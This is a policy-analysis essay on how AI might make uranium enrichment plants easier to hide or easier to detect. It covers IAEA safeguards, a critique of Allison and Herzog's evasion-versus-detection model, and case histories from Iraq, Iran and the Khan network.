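The IAEA has to check the plants that a state has declared and also find out whether it has others. At a declared plant, inspectors can use the same conservation rule that fixes how much uranium a batch of fuel needs. Uranium that enters a plant either leaves it or stays inside, so

opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

should come to zero, apart from measurement errors. Inspectors check these figures, use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits, and wipe surfaces to collect dust that might contain uranium at an undeclared level of enrichment. A smaller plant would not weaken these checks. It might even make them easier, because there would be less uranium inside to measure.

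Undeclared plants are the harder problem, and smaller plants would make it worse. Analysts look for them in satellite images, which can show new buildings, roads and power lines, and sometimes heat from a working plant. Customs and intelligence agencies watch for unusual purchases, and some governments have human sources or intercept communications. NTI expects images to be less useful against laser plants, which may be smaller and use less electricity. It suggests that states could report more of their laser work to the IAEA, which would let inspectors deal with some of the problem at declared sites, where they are most effective.

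### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog treat detection as a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They give each side a score and subtract one from the other:

index = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to evade detection, D is the ability to detect, and t is the number of years since 2025. The index starts at 20 − 50 = −30. A negative number means that detection is ahead.

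Evasion follows an S-curve,

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where g is the growth rate. The score begins at 20, grows almost exponentially for a while, and levels off at 120, a ceiling that stands for the limits that physics and materials impose. Allison and Herzog chose this shape because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, and a model that they train for drug discovery or spreadsheets also picks up skills that a weapons programme could use.

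In the model, detection improves in steps because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis. For example, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In the basic version of the model, the detection score rises from 50 to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven.

Another formula converts the index into a chance of detection. When the two scores are equal, a secret programme has a roughly even chance of escaping notice. As the evasion score rises above the other, the chance of detection falls towards a minimum of 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume that, worldwide, a state starts a secret programme once every 20 years on average. From this they calculate R, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, and the probability of at least one, which is 1 −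 e^(−R).

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time for evasion | Evasion overtakes detection after | R | Chance of at least one undetected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |

In "Limited AI", models stop improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. In "Transformative AI", they help build their own successors, and evasion is close to its maximum by the third year.

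The growth rate affects these results almost entirely by changing the date on which evasion takes the lead. Before that date nearly every attempt fails, and afterwards about nine in ten succeed. If T is the date in years, then

R ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − T).

For Transformative AI, R is 0.045 × 8.9, or 0.40. The model assumes so few attempts that even if evasion had been ahead of detection from the first day, R would be only 0.45 and the chance of an undetected attempt 36 percent.

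Assuming that states behave differently makes a much bigger difference. In another version, the rate of attempts rises as much as fourfold once evasion is far ahead of detection, because governments notice that they could avoid being caught. The chance of an undetected attempt under Transformative AI then rises from 33 to 76 percent. Under Limited AI it stays at 16 percent, because evasion never gets far enough ahead to encourage more attempts.

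Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", a package of three larger improvements in detection that begins after one year. Under Limited AI, it cuts the risk from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, partly because the calculation stops at ten years. By the same formula, evasion would overtake detection about four months later. Under Transformative AI, the moonshot delays the date when evasion overtakes detection by only about four months and lowers the risk from 33 to 32 percent.

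### How much the numbers can bear

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the world detection score of 50 or the evasion score of 20. Those two numbers reflect a common view among specialists that detection is well ahead of evasion. Allison and Herzog say the model is a way to organise thinking and does not predict the future.

The growth rates come from other fields. The three-year doubling time matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, and the seven-month one matches the recent pace of some AI capabilities. Using the faster rate means assuming that hiding a plant gets easier as quickly as AI models improve at their own tasks. That is doubtful, because hiding a plant also involves construction, equipment and people, which have changed much more slowly than software.

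The model's assumed ceilings also determine whether evasion overtakes detection. In the basic version, evasion can reach 120 and detection stops at 59, so evasion eventually takes the lead at any positive growth rate. If evasion's ceiling were 50, it would never take the lead, and the risk would stay much lower even with Transformative AI. The paper contains no evidence that evasion's true ceiling is above the level detection can reach.

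The formula also overstates the chance of detection today. At the starting gap of 30 points, it gives a secret programme a more than 99.999 percent chance of being discovered. Allison and Herzog meant the formula to fit the IAEA's goal of an approximately 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, and even that figure is hard to reconcile with what happened in Iraq. They support their rate of attempts partly by counting the secret programmes that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found.

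Some of Allison and Herzog's policy proposals would help less than their paper implies. By their formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the risk in the fastest scenarios by only about 6 percent, not by half as they report. They also conclude that when evasion improves quickly, introducing a detection technology two years sooner helps more than doubling its effect. This holds in the Transformative AI scenario, but moving the first improvement from year three to year one keeps detection ahead for less than two extra months.

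The model still helps show which disagreements matter. Someone who thinks AI will make plants easier to hide over decades, and that most states don't want the bomb, should expect little change in the next ten years. Fast progress would be very worrying if many states hold back only because they fear discovery. Kemp's view that most capable states have chosen to stay non-nuclear would support the lower rate of attempts, though those choices could change.

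### AI as an aid to detection

AI is also improving the tools for finding plants. According to Allison and Herzog, intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, including digital replicas of plants that help reveal unusual activity in the real ones. The organisation preparing for the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Software that searches heat images for nuclear sites has shown early promise but cannot yet find them by itself.

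This kind of search is difficult because the targets are rare. Suppose a region has 100,000 industrial buildings and one secret plant, and a program flags 95 percent of real plants and 1 percent of ordinary buildings. It will probably flag the plant, along with about 1,000 ordinary buildings. If trade records provide a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, only about ten ordinary buildings will be flagged by both tests, few enough for analysts to investigate closely, and the plant will still have a 90 percent chance of being flagged by both. Real data sources are never fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but combining them is probably where AI can help most.

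Attempts to detect weapons programmes with machine learning have had mixed results so far. *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, cites an American laboratory's attempt to find signs of such programmes in news articles. The machine learning system missed risks that experts already knew about. That was in 2021, and language models have since become much better at interpreting text. Montgomery also warns that analysts may not trust a result if the system can't explain it. This concern still applies, because a government that accuses another of building a secret plant needs evidence it can show to others.

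Institutions may adopt new detection tools more slowly than the technology develops. Allison and Herzog warn that a promising detection program can go unused for years while an agency tests it and member states argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. Diplomats have also paid little attention to detection. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* finds that discussions of new technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have overwhelmingly concerned military uses, such as AI in nuclear command systems. National intelligence agencies have fewer people to persuade, so they will probably adopt the new tools first.

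### Whether states can absorb new technology

Montgomery doubts that AI will change the balance much in either direction. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, with obstacles at each. First, when a state seeks access to the technology, other countries can interfere through export controls, better monitoring or sabotage. Second, when the state tries to use the technology, it may lack the practical skill or industry required. Third, when it tries to fit the technology into an existing programme, it may be hampered by bad governance, or a programme organised around one method may be hard to switch to another. Fourth, other countries react by trying to limit the effects through arms control, confidence-building measures and stronger norms.

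Montgomery's main example is the network through which A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He argues that the network slowed proliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a machine its designers had already abandoned, and he lacked their practical knowledge. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two.

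The customers also bought similar parts, which intelligence agencies could look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory until the authorities stopped the ship. Discovering the network exposed parts of its customers' programmes as well as Pakistan's.

This was at best a partial success for non-proliferation. Pakistan got the bomb, and Montgomery accepts that North Korea chose a better design, learned to make the parts at home and probably enlarged its stockpile as a result. Nobody can know how Iran and Libya would have done without Khan's help. The history does show that access to a technology can be worth much less than it appears, and that relying on suppliers creates evidence.

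AI may not fit the pattern as well as centrifuges do. Khan's customers received drawings and parts but had no one to explain the designers' choices, and language models are good at explaining things. Allison and Herzog also reply that general-purpose AI is spreading commercially, so governments will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. Montgomery's argument is stronger at the later stages, because a chatbot cannot make a government well run or stop its rivals from reacting. That argument would be weaker if AI improved so quickly that a programme finished before anyone reacted, the danger described in Allison and Herzog's model.

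### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's enrichment plants went unnoticed despite their size. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth $5 billion to $10 billion. Inspectors found a factory for electromagnetic separation, the wartime method that uses even more energy than gaseous diffusion. Davis and Kay judged that this factory had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

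Other countries had missed most of this. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, there had been years of speculation in the press but no hard information, and national governments held what little outsiders knew. One of the inspectors' first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. They found centrifuge technology, but the electromagnetic factory was the more advanced threat. In April 1991, after losing the Gulf War, Iraq submitted a declaration that left out its enrichment plants, according to an IAEA text on the Federation of American Scientists website.

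The IAEA inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s, but it checked only what Iraq had declared. The enrichment programme came to light only after the ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to look elsewhere. An Iraqi defector also helped by telling American officials about the work. Even a big plant was therefore hard to detect without access, informants or a reason to look in the right place.

Making plants smaller could do more to hide a programme today than it would have in the 1980s, when even Iraq's enormous programme escaped notice. Satellite images were scarce then, and few people outside governments could get good ones. Private companies now photograph much of the world every day, so a programme as large as Iraq's would be much harder to miss.

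### Iran's enrichment sites

Iran also kept its centrifuge enrichment programme secret at first. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordo. Neither plant had started large-scale enrichment by the time it was revealed, so other governments had time to respond, and inspectors visited both regularly for years afterwards.

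On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the United States later joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the new plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers also hit. But in November 2026 the IAEA told its members it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

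Inspectors returned to Iran for a time, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged sites, as the director general of the IAEA (2025) told its board. Access has been worse since a new war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites. Inspectors saw the Bushehr power station in September, but according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, they could not enter the other sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years.

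The agency also does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent uranium-235, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Russia and China agree with Iran that the attacks should end first.

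Satellite images can provide some of the information that inspectors used to collect. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. Images can support this statement because construction is visible from above.

Satellite images are much worse at showing what a building is for. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, described a fortified site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports that satellite images narrowed the start of earthworks to a five-day period in December 2025, and showed a road in January and rubble from tunnelling in April. The outer security fence will enclose about 50 square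 kilometres. The institute still could not tell what the site was for. It thought missiles or other weapons were possible and could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

A site that covers as much land as a small city is therefore easy to find, but its purpose is hard to determine, even if it is underground. Iran's nuclear chief says the country built nuclear sites underground because the United States and Israel might attack them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). This explanation is convenient for Iran, but bombing has given every government with a nuclear programme a reason to protect its plants, whatever it plans to do with them.

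The uncertainty at Isfahan began with a war and has continued because of a political dispute, so size has not been the main problem in Iran. A laser plant or a 3D-printed centrifuge would make such a site harder to identify from outside, but an inspector inside would recognise enrichment equipment of almost any size. If AI does shrink plants, inspectors' access will become more important, and it depends on agreements that better image analysis cannot replace.

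### Traces that remain

Enrichment would leave some evidence however much the technique improved. Every design needs uranium feed, which someone has to mine, buy or take from an existing stock, and most of it is left over as tails. Monitoring mines, trade and stocks would therefore stay useful even if enrichment plants became tiny.

Heat is a less permanent clue. Almost all the electricity a plant uses ends up as heat, so 3D-printed centrifuges give off as much heat as ordinary ones that use the same power. Montgomery says heat helped analysts identify what is probably a secret enrichment plant at Kangson in North Korea. A more efficient technique would give off less heat, and physical limits allow such large gains in efficiency that the heat may become too faint to detect.

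Purchases can reveal a nuclear programme, but they can also mislead. North Korea once ordered aluminium tubes that suggested it was building centrifuges, and samples of the tubes that it later gave the American government carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, which the United States cited as evidence of a nuclear programme before invading in 2003, but those tubes were for rockets. AI that searches trade records will find more suspicious orders of both kinds, so agencies will still need other evidence before they act.

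People also leave traces when they travel, publish, talk or defect. Each worker at a plant is a possible informant. Automation could reduce the number of workers, but a government would still need people it trusted to choose the goal, supply the uranium and run the machines. It would also have to keep the machines' records secret, and AI systems that manage a large project may produce many of them.

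Uranium that a state enriched in the past is harder to deal with, because its feed and much of its waste are already accounted for. A plant that started from Iran's missing stock would need far less enrichment work than one that started from ore. It would also need no new natural uranium, so inspectors could not find it by following uranium from the mines. They would have to find the stock itself, as they would after a theft, and the IAEA has been unable to verify where Iran's is since June 2025.
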